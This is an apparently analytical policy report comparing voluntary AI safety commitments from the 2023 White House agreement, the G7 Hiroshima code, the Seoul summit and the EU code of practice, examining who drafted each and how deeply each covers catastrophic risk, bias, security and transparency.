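# Who negotiated the voluntary AI commitments, and which risks the commitments cover

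## The question and the terms of comparison

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise by a company to develop or release artificial intelligence in a stated way, with no legal penalty in the text for breaking it. Governments began collecting such promises from the largest AI companies in 2023, when few countries had any law on the subject, and they still do. The promises concern models that help someone build a weapon, theft of the models, discrimination, and fake images that pass for real ones. The emphasis on each danger varies a good deal between texts.

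This report compares two sets of voluntary AI commitments. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) mentions bias in three of the eight, those on testing, public reporting and research. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to a second set at a summit in Seoul, which centres on severe risks and on when a company should stop developing a model. All seven of the July 2023 companies signed it, as did Cohere and IBM, which had joined the White House commitments in September 2023.

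The Seoul text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not contain the word "bias". One sentence follows the eight White House headings in their original order but omits the phrases on bias, fairness and privacy. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the signatory Cohere, still counted bias among "the most pressing concerns" in the UK government's press release for the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

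The same companies signed two rather different lists of risks. Perhaps different people drafted the second list, or the British and Korean hosts wanted something that the Biden administration had not. The general question is whether the parties to a negotiation predict which risks the text covers and how demanding the commitments are on each.

### The agreements

The US government was the only convener of the 2023 White House commitments, and only companies signed them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

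In October 2023, the governments of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies then chaired by Japan, agreed among themselves on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima code). They addressed it to organisations that develop advanced AI. The code allows companies, universities, public bodies and civil-society groups (non-profits that speak for the public or for affected people) to endorse it.

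Britain and South Korea jointly organized the Seoul commitments. The first sixteen signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice followed on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil-society groups and others (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The code is voluntary but exists to help companies comply with a binding law, the EU's AI Act.

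The year 2026 brought a cluster of agreements:

- In February the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Indian and global AI companies endorsed, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported.
- In June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme under which companies give the US government early access to new models, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported. The administration finalised the framework in August but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.
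- In late September six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a roundtable with Trump, an event that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described.
- In November President Macron of France launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are among its signatories, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

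### Who was at the table

The phrase "at the table" can refer to four different roles. The *convener* is the government or body that calls the negotiation and decides whom to invite. The *drafter* writes the text and decides which comments to accept. A *consulted party* gives its views but neither drafts nor signs. A *signatory* publicly accepts the text, whether or not it helped write it.

The list of companies that signed the EU code doesn't show who wrote it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, from Amazon and OpenAI to small European firms, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. None of them drafted the code. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the work, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment in meetings or in writing, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose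 AI Code of Practice*. Companies that build general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The list also omits Meta, which reviewed the code and refused to sign it, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

For other texts, the drafter is harder to identify. In 2024 the UK government announced that Britain and Korea had "secured commitment" from the sixteen companies. In the same press release, Korea's science minister credited the companies with establishing the commitments "in collaboration with" the two governments. These accounts differ on who wrote the commitments, and the companies' signatures are consistent with either.

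The date of signing also matters, because a late signature is evidence that a company could accept a text but hardly evidence that the company shaped it. Apple joined the White House commitments when the text was already a year old. Four companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai) joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, nine months after the summit (MLex, 2025).

### The risks under comparison

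A few technical terms recur in all the agreements. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The boundary varies between texts. The Seoul definition includes models that match the most advanced ones, while the July 2023 White House text, where it mentions particular models, applies only to models more powerful than any released by then. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. *Red-teaming* means testing a model by trying to make it do harm or fail.

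The comparison covers four groups of risk.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of mass harm, for example through biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. The Seoul text instead uses the term "severe risks", and EU law uses "systemic risks", a wider category that also includes harm to fundamental rights.

*Bias and discrimination* means unfair treatment of people because of the group they belong to, as when a hiring tool marks down women's applications.

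*Security* means protecting model weights from theft, by outsiders or staff, and protecting a released model from people who try to get round its safeguards. Commitments on misuse can therefore fall under either security or catastrophic risk. A promise to test whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen belongs under catastrophic risk, while a promise to pay outsiders for reporting ways round a model's safeguards belongs under security.

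*Transparency* covers what a company discloses to the public, users and governments, from reports on a model's limits to labels on AI-generated video. It is a remedy for the risk of secrecy rather than a risk itself. It also overlaps with the other categories, since a company can report on bias or on weapons tests. A clause that requires a public report on bias therefore counts under both transparency and bias.

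### Coverage and depth

*Coverage* is whether a text addresses a given risk at all. Coverage alone would treat a passing mention of bias the same as a detailed testing regime, so the comparison also needs *depth*, or how much the text requires. The table illustrates the depth scale with four versions of an invented clause about bias.

| Depth | Meaning | The invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | "The company will test each new model before release." |
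| 1 | Named as a concern or research aim | "The company recognises that models can treat groups unfairly and supports research on the problem." |
| 2 | A required action | "Before release, the company will test each new model for unfair treatment of groups." |
| 3 | A required action with a criterion for success or a stopping condition | "Before release, the company will test each new model for unfair treatment of groups, and will withhold it if error rates between any two groups differ by more than five percentage points." |

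The first version might well lead a conscientious company to test for bias, but its wording doesn't require testing, so it scores 0. Outsiders can check a promise that scores 3, but not one that scores 2. Under the third version, a company could run one weak test, find an alarming result and release the model without breaking its promise.

When scoring a clause, "will", "commit to" and "should" all count as requiring an action, even though no court enforces them. "Are encouraged to" does not count, so a clause that uses it stays at 1. If a text addresses a risk in several places, it gets the score of its highest-scoring clause on that risk. The scores show only order, and the distance from 1 to 2 need not equal the distance from 2 to 3, so an average across risks would mean very little.

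Researchers have had the same difficulty scoring companies. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments contain no criteria that settle whether a company has done enough, so they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are their published plans for measuring severe risks and for responding when a model reaches a risk threshold. It also finds that the promises are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

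Depth of wording does not show how well companies keep a commitment. The White House commitment on model weights is fairly specific, with limits on staff access and a programme to detect insider threats, yet the sixteen companies in the study by Wang and colleagues averaged 17% on it, against 53% overall. Some of that gap may reflect secrecy, since the scores rest on public documents and companies have reasons to keep their security arrangements private. A promise can also score 3 for depth without carrying any legal penalty for breaking it.

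### Four explanations and what would count against them

**The parties protect their interests.** On this account, people with influence over a text make it firm on what they want and vague on what would hurt them. A text that companies negotiate alone should go into detail on the security of model weights, which the White House document describes as "core intellectual property", and cover stopping conditions and disclosure only briefly. If civil-rights groups had a real part in the drafting, the text should cover bias in more detail.

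Two observations would count against this explanation: a burdensome stopping condition in a text that only companies and a host government worked on, or thin treatment of bias in a text with many civil-society participants. But the explanation is hard to test because interests can be interpreted broadly. A company might accept a stopping condition because it gets to set the threshold, or because its rivals accept the same one, and if every outcome suits somebody's interest, the explanation predicts nothing. Complaints about a text are also weak evidence of who influenced it. Industry groups called the EU code too restrictive, while civil-society and safety advocates called its drafters too deferential to companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Both camps evidently thought the code could be influenced, but their complaints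 don't show who influenced it.

The content of a text also partly affects who signs it. Meta did not sign the EU code, and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. A match between the signatories and the risks covered could therefore arise even if no signatory had changed the text.

The government that calls the meeting chooses which risks to cover, and companies agree to its agenda, within reason. Coverage should then follow the host's priorities and change when the host changes, even if the companies stay the same. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, traces how the summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 moved from existential risk to the real-world impact of AI by the 2026 summit in New Delhi. Another example is the March 2026 pledge on electricity bills, announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer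 Protection Pledge* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had all signed both the 2023 and the 2024 commitments, joined Oracle and xAI in making it.

If a host pressed for the commitments to cover a risk and failed, that would count against the explanation that hosts' priorities shape coverage. So would two hosts with opposed priorities whose commitments covered the same risks. Evidence of what a host wanted has to come from sources other than the finished text, such as earlier speeches or the summit programme, because inferring it from the text would make the argument circular.

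**A statute fixes the scope.** Where a law orders a code and lists its subjects, the participants may have little say over which subjects it covers, though they could still affect its depth. Only the EU code is a clear candidate for this explanation. Article 56 of the AI Act mandates codes to help apply the Act's provisions on general-purpose models, which include transparency, copyright and systemic risk, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If the explanation is right, the code should cover exactly those subjects, however many participants asked for more, and bias could enter only as a kind of systemic risk. A chapter on something outside the Act, or a missing statutory subject, would be evidence against it. The explanation does not apply to the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts, because no statute ordered them.

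**Drafters copy earlier texts.** Officials with a summit date to meet start from the last document that everyone accepted. If so, later texts should repeat the phrases of earlier ones, in the same order and with the same gaps, whoever the new parties are. Acknowledgements of earlier work are common. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), for example, mentions both the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork. But such mentions may only be polite, and shared wording is much better evidence of copying. Fresh wording and a new selection of risks would count against copying. So would deletions from a passage that is otherwise unchanged, because copying doesn't explain a decision to cut words.

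These explanations are compatible. A host can choose which earlier text to copy, and companies can lobby over a statute years before anyone drafts a code under it. The agreements are too few for statistical analysis, so the remaining option is to compare pairs of texts, and most pairs differ in several ways at once. Nine companies signed both the July 2023 and May 2024 texts, but by the second the convener had changed, companies from Asia, Europe and the Middle East had joined, and the Hiroshima code had appeared. The Washington texts of 2023 and September 2026 are somewhat easier to compare. Five of the six companies in the later one (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) had also signed the earlier one, and the convener was again the White House, under a different president.

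## The 2023 White House commitments: one government and seven companies

The White House and seven companies produced the first set of commitments in eleven weeks. On 4 May 2023 the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a White House meeting, which Fortune (2023) previewed the same day. On 21 July executives from those four companies and from Amazon, Meta and Inflection joined President Biden to announce the finished text. It is harder to establish how much of the text the companies wrote.

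### From the May meeting to the announcement

In April, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other firms to discuss the cybersecurity risks of AI tools. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that she also urged them to consider watermarking, which means embedding a signal in AI-generated images or sound so that software can recognise it later. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the administration's July fact sheet, reports that after the May meeting the White House hosted another, at the companies' request, on cybersecurity threats and best practices. The companies later made separate commitments on cybersecurity and watermarking.

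Officials met separately with unions and civil-rights groups. On 30 June they heard union leaders' worries about jobs, health, privacy and civil rights, according to a White House (2023) readout. On 12 July Vice President Harris met ten leaders of consumer, labour and civil-rights organisations, including the head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose remarks CDT (2023) published. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris’s Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor* (2023) lists all ten and the harms they described: scammers using AI to target older people, a biased algorithm that had cost women job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks.

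That meeting took place nine days before the announcement, probably too late to change much in a text that seven companies had to accept. The fact sheet lists the meeting among the administration's other work on AI and gives no indication that the ten leaders commented on the commitments.

The official account counts 20 foreign governments, but not American civil society, among the parties consulted. The July fact sheet names the governments, from Australia and Brazil to Kenya and the UK, and states that the administration had "already consulted on the voluntary commitments" with them. The September fact sheet says this consultation took place "in developing these commitments", which implies an earlier and larger role. Neither document describes what the governments saw or asked for. Common Dreams (2023) reported that Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum had pointed out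 the absence of the European Union from the list, which does include France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

### Who wrote the text

The best evidence on the drafting comes from *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Politico's November 2023 profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led Biden's AI strategy. According to the profile, the White House told the four chief executives in May to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office, working with the companies, then "cobbled together a document laying out what the firms might agree to". Officials told critics who found the result toothless that it was what was possible in a month.

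Other descriptions are compatible with this one. OpenAI wrote of a process "coordinated by the White House", and Nick Clegg of Meta called it "White House-led". O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the administration "brokered" the safeguards. So Reed's office drafted the commitments in the sense that it assembled the text, but at least some of the companies did more than sign. A list of things that firms might agree to is also unlikely to include anything that one of them firmly refused.

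The published accounts don't show which company proposed which clause, or what the White House asked for and failed to get. It is also unclear when Amazon, Meta and Inflection, which were absent from the May meeting, entered the talks. Slightly more is public about the White House's 2026 testing framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft.

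Some independent evidence indicates what the White House wanted. In May, two months before the text appeared, FedScoop reported that Neuberger was pushing for watermarking. Reed told Politico that he worried about people's ability to tell what is real, and that voice cloning kept him up at night. Alondra Nelson, who reported to him as head of the White House science office, said he was particularly committed to keeping algorithms from worsening bias. These interviews are weaker evidence than the report about Neuberger because they appeared after the announcement, when people could fit their stated priorities to the result. They still make it plausible that the commitments on watermarking and bias came from the government. The government and the companies both wanted a commitment on cybersecurity, and the text can't show whose influence counted.

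### What the eight commitments require

The July White House text groups the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. The first is red-teaming, both by the company's own staff and by outside experts, for all major public releases of new models within scope. Companies "will ensure that they give significant attention" to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model that makes weapons easier to develop, acquire or use
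- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination"

The entries on weapons and cyberattacks roughly describe what a tester should look for. The seven-word entry on bias doesn't specify a group of people, a use such as hiring, or a kind of test. It lists bias only as an example of a societal risk, so a company could argue that it had complied by testing for political misinformation instead. None of the five entries has a threshold, so even an alarming result on bioweapons would not oblige a company to hold a model back.

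Under the second commitment, companies set up or join a forum to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They engage with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate".

The security commitments are more concrete. Commitment 3, on unreleased model weights, requires secure storage, limits on staff access and a programme for detecting insider threats. That programme must be consistent with the protections for the company's most valuable trade secrets, which is close to a standard, but outsiders can't see those protections and so can't check the promise. Commitment 4 is to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in existing reward schemes. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a reprint of a New York Times report, noted that the companies had an interest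 in protecting their intellectual property anyway.

Commitment 5 covers watermarks and other ways to trace the origin of content. The mark should identify the service or model that made a piece of audio or video, and companies must build tools for checking whether their own systems made it. The commitment exempts the default voices of AI assistants and does not cover written text. Commitment 6 requires companies to report publicly on significant new models. The reports should cover safety evaluations, limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

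Commitment 7 covers research into societal risks, and commitment 8 is a promise to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer. The title of commitment 7 mentions bias, but in the text the companies only "recognize the importance" of avoiding bias and discrimination. The actions they commit to concern trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy, children and the risks of AI in general. In its fact sheet, the administration announced that the companies "commit to rolling out AI that mitigates" bias and similar dangers, but the commitments contain no such promise about bias.

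All four groups of risk score 2 on the depth scale from 0 to 3. Catastrophic risk and bias score 2 because both are on the red-teaming list, security because of the rules on model weights, and transparency because of the public reports and watermarks. None scores 3, because the text has no stopping condition and no test of success that an outsider could apply. The text still covers weapons, cyberattacks and theft of models in more detail than bias.

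Limiting the commitments to models more powerful than the July 2023 frontier further weakens their treatment of bias. Software that ranks job applications is usually much simpler than those models, so the hiring discrimination that Harris heard about on 12 July largely fell outside the commitments. Watermarked audio might help a little against scams. The commitments do not address the automated monitoring of warehouse workers, and workers appear only in commitment 8, as people who need training to benefit from AI.

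### The September revision

In September 2023, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed a revised version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It has the same eight headings, but the wording around them differs in several places.

| Passage | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Presents the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations | None |
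| Technology | "AI technology" | "generative AI (foundation) model technology" |
| Models in scope | More powerful than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples | More powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model |
| Differences between companies | No clause | Responsibilities depend on a company's role, and risk management depends on what each system can do |
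| Red-teaming hazards | Significant attention to all five | Significant attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |
| Red-teaming and information sharing | No legal qualifier | "consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" |
| Commitments 3 to 8 | Original wording | Same wording |

The new scope is stricter for any company behind the leaders. Suppose a company whose best model is well below GPT-4 releases a better one that is still below GPT-4. The September wording commits the company to red-teaming the new model and publishing a report on it, while the July wording commits it to neither. The change makes little difference to a company at the frontier, since its own best model is roughly the industry's best.

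The other changes mostly make the text less strict. "Where relevant" lets a company decide that a hazard, whether bias or weapons, doesn't apply to its product. The clause on contracts gives a company a reason to withhold information that a client wants kept private.

No public account identifies who asked for these changes. The newcomers had the most obvious motives. Adobe makes image generators, so testing whether its models help with pathogens would be a waste of effort, and firms that handle clients' data have good reason to want their contracts protected. But White House staff could have foreseen these problems without any lobbying. A wish for lighter duties can't explain the change of scope, because the July wording would have required very little of companies whose models trailed GPT-4. Together, the edits look more like an attempt to fit the text to a more varied group of companies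 than a simple weakening. The missing preamble is weak evidence of a retreat, since the White House still promised an executive order and legislation in the accompanying fact sheet.

The new signatories neither added nor removed a risk. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) quotes Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, complaining in July that newcomers "don't have a say". He seems to have been right about which risks the text covers, though the newcomers' arrival at least coincided with real changes to its scope and qualifiers. It isn't clear that the September scope binds the original seven companies even morally, and OpenAI's announcement reproduces the July wording. Apple signed later, after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

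### What the companies could document

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the commitments. They scored the 16 signatories only on material the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 if the evidence fell short or the team found none.

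The median score was 50% and the mean was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied more between commitments than between most of the companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
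|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The 92% average for watermarks includes companies that make no audio or images and got full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

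The paper reports two averages for weight security because it scores Palantir differently in the abstract and the results table. In the abstract, the average is 17%, with eleven companies at zero, including Palantir. In the results table, Palantir gets full marks by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. The overall mean of 53% also includes Palantir's default marks, so 23% is the fairer comparison. Among the companies that didn't receive default marks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, but each could document only two of the three measures.

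The study contains very little on bias. Its four indicators for commitment 7 are whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. This gap is largely due to the drafting, since the commitment's sentence on bias names no action to look for. But Wang and colleagues took some other indicators from the titles of commitments, and the title of commitment 7 includes a promise of research on avoiding bias, so they could have included an indicator for it. They did not count Adobe's published research on fairness as safety research.

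Two other indicators include bias. The first is whether a company reports on societal risks "such as fairness and bias", and OpenAI earned that point with material on weapons risks and the effects of AI on occupations. The second is whether red-teaming covers every hazard on the list, which only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied. Amazon tested for fairness but failed that indicator because the team found no evidence that it tested for self-replication. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about a company's work on bias from its total score.

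Secrecy may also have lowered scores on commitments other than weight security, since the companies had promised to publish material only under commitment 6. The scores don't measure what signing changed, because the study has none from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. All 16 also got a point for belonging to the same government consortium on AI safety. In July 2023, experts told the New York Times that the companies' practices already reflected the commitments, while a White House official told reporters that some of the commitments would change the status quo, according to FedScoop.

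The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The four companies from the May meeting had the four highest scores, averaging 78%. They may have steered the text towards things they already did. But they were also leading developers, and in July 2023 they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, so they might have scored highest even if others had written the text.

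The White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders had to ask the companies what they had done. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, emailed Amazon's press office to ask. A communications manager replied that Amazon was still waiting for information because of "multiple unexpected absences".

### Closed talks and the promised law

Critics objected to the choice of participants and the lack of penalties. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that executives belonged in the conversation but "should not be leading" it, and that people without a profit motive should have a voice. The news digest Improve the News, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House AI Safeguards*, summarized the critics' objection as one to a vague "closed-door meeting" with executives. The privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces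 New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement gave no method for holding companies to account.

Some critics had good access to the White House. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had attended the 12 July meeting, welcomed the commitments but wanted enforceable requirements on harms "including bias and discrimination". James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group where Reed had once worked, said that many technology companies don't live up to voluntary pledges. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who helped write its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, saw "good stuff" in the process but called the content a mixed bag.

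The administration agreed that promises were not enough. At the ceremony Biden said that managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told NPR that the government would use "every lever" to enforce the commitments but also needed legislation. By September the administration was calling the commitments "an important bridge to government action". In the text, the companies say they intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

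The New York Times report described the companies' motives less favorably, presenting the commitments partly as an effort to forestall or shape legislation. A company could sign for that reason while the White House sincerely wanted a law, and the commitments would be worded the same way.

The argument that the commitments are a bridge to legislation is a fair answer to the complaint about penalties, at least if a law follows, but a poor answer to the complaint about who took part. A one-month deadline might explain why officials didn't open the drafting to civil-rights groups, but they had time to consult 20 governments.

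In October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and the G7 reused some of the voluntary commitments' wording in its own code of conduct. Trump later revoked the order, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

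## The G7 Hiroshima code: a text agreed by governments

The seven G7 governments and the European Union, which also attends G7 meetings, negotiated the Hiroshima code between May and October 2023. Companies could lobby them, but the code did not need any company's agreement. Much of it repeats what companies had accepted at the White House in July, so comparing the two texts shows what governments changed when they did not need companies to sign.

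### From Hiroshima to the October text

G7 digital ministers discussed ChatGPT at a meeting in Japan at the end of April. One participant called the talks "very intense", and Asia News Network (2023) reported that the countries differed in their attitudes to AI. In May the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI called the Hiroshima AI Process.

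Meanwhile, the EU and the United States started work on their own code. On 31 May, Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, said she expected a draft within weeks. She wanted the code to serve as a stopgap until the EU's AI Act took effect, according to Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023). Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) reported that the plan was to present it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal and then encourage companies to sign.

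In July, while Japan was still collecting G7 members' views on a framework, Table.Media's *International rules for AI* (2023) reported, based on information from Brussels, that Washington found the work too slow and was making its own push. Nine days later, Biden announced the company commitments. In the announcement, the White House also promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

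The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, supplied analysis, but nothing in the published documents suggests that it drafted the code. According to a G7 statement, on 7 September the ministers endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, along with work on guiding principles, a code for developers and joint projects. The code builds on AI principles that the OECD adopted in 2019. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reported that the governments reached agreement during a visit to the US by Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister. The leaders published the code on 30 October.

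Public accounts document only general disagreements between the governments, and none identifies a clause that one government wanted and another resisted. *G7 countries agree to artificial intelligence code of conduct for companies* (2023), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, contrasted the EU's drive to regulate with the more hands-off approach of Japan and the US. The Government of Japan has since acknowledged that the wording has "a certain level of abstraction" so that parties with different views could agree to it. The code also lets each jurisdiction implement it in its own way.

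### One week of consultation

The public could comment on the guiding principles, a shorter companion to the code with nearly the same eleven headings. The European Commission ran a survey on the draft from 13 to 20 October to inform the EU's position, according to the form that the consulting firm EY (2023) filled in. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023) does not list hazards, and it mentions neither bias nor any kind of weapon. The list first appeared in the code, ten days after the survey closed, so respondents could not comment on the passage that most determines which risks the code covers.

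Three responses give some idea of what different parties wanted. SIIA (2023), a software-industry association, sent comments to the US State and Commerce departments. Davies wrote *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles* on behalf of Connected by Data, a civil-society group that wants communities to have a say over data. The third response came from EY.

| Request | From | Outcome |
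|---|---|---|
| Cover only models more powerful than the current frontier | SIIA | "Advanced" systems became "the most advanced" systems |
| Concentrate watermarking on pictures, video and audio, where the technology works better | SIIA | All content, but only "where technically feasible" |
| Replace safeguards for copyrighted training data with a reminder to obey existing law | SIIA | The code has both, but only encourages the safeguards |
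| Commit to sharing information on incidents, instead of "work towards" it | Connected by Data | "Work towards" stayed |
| Make public disclosure of incidents mandatory | Connected by Data | Not adopted |
| Add a principle on involving affected communities | Connected by Data | No new principle, though action 9 mentions community groups |
| Expect independent certification in the riskiest cases | EY | Not adopted; the code encourages self-assessment |

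SIIA got more of what it asked for than Connected by Data did. SIIA's letter may not be the reason, since it is dated only six days before the code was published, and the US government had its own reasons to bring the code closer to commitments it had just negotiated. Three responses are also a small sample.

In another late change, the governments deleted a phrase about systems "that violate human rights". The draft had a rule against developing or deploying such systems, and SIIA had asked the G7 to limit it to harms a developer could reasonably expect. The remaining rule is against developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to human rights, among other things.

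### The eleven actions

All eight White House commitments have a counterpart among the eleven actions in the code, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes in full. The other three actions cover risk-management policies (action 5), technical standards (action 10) and training data (action 11). Several actions belong to more than one of the four risk groups, and action 9, on using AI for problems such as climate change and health, belongs to none.

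| Risk group | Actions | Main contents | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 1, 2, 5, 8 | Test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks found, watch for misuse after release, keep a risk-management policy, fund research | 2 |
| Bias and discrimination | 1, 3, 8, 11 | Test for bias, report on it and fund research; the code only encourages checks on training data | 2 |
| Security | 2, 4, 6 | Store model weights securely, limit access, detect insider threats, share information on attempts to get round safeguards | 2 |
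| Transparency | 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 | Publish reports on new releases, disclose governance policies, mark AI-generated content | 2 |

These depth scores match those for the White House text. The rule against posing "substantial risks" comes closest to a 3, because it effectively bars companies from releasing some systems. But the code gives no measure of "substantial", so a company could release almost anything and still claim to have complied.

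Action 1 goes further than the White House text in one respect. In the White House text, the companies promised to test for hazards but not to act on the results. Action 1 asks organisations to test at several points in a system's life and to take "appropriate mitigation" against the risks they find.

The code also covers human rights and democratic values, which the White House text does not mention. Both appear in the code's preamble, hazard list and research agenda, and the code calls for publishing details of any evaluation of risks to human rights. Disinformation is also new as a named risk, although the companies had already promised to watermark audio and images, which addressed part of the problem.

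The code makes a smaller addition on personal data. The companies had promised in general terms to advance privacy. The code asks organisations more specifically to disclose, where appropriate, their policies on personal data, user prompts and outputs, and to devote attention to possible breaches of data-protection law.

The White House text protects only the companies' own intellectual property. The code also covers other people's work, including copyrighted material, but organisations "are encouraged" to respect it, so this provision scores 1. Under the code, reports on incidents and risks should also safeguard intellectual property, which keeps the protection for companies.

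### The two hazard lists

The G7 code and the White House commitments both list hazards testers should attend to. The code's first five entries follow the White House list in the same order, and the last two are new.

| White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Adds nuclear weapons and a mention of non-state actors |
| Cyber capabilities | "Offensive" cyber capabilities, otherwise almost identical |
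| Tool use and control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure, under the label of health and safety |
| Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Adds risks to individuals and communities, and breaches of privacy and data-protection law |
| No entry | Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation |
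| No entry | A chain reaction that could harm a whole city, field of activity or community |

The shared wording is too long and too specific to be a coincidence:

- On cyberattacks, both texts add that such capabilities could have "useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include in a system". These words end a run of 27 that are identical in the two documents.
- On theft of model weights, both call for "a robust insider threat detection program consistent with protections" for the organisation's most valuable secrets. This passage has 20 identical words in a row.
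- On AI-generated content, both want data that "should include an identifier of the service or model that created the content".

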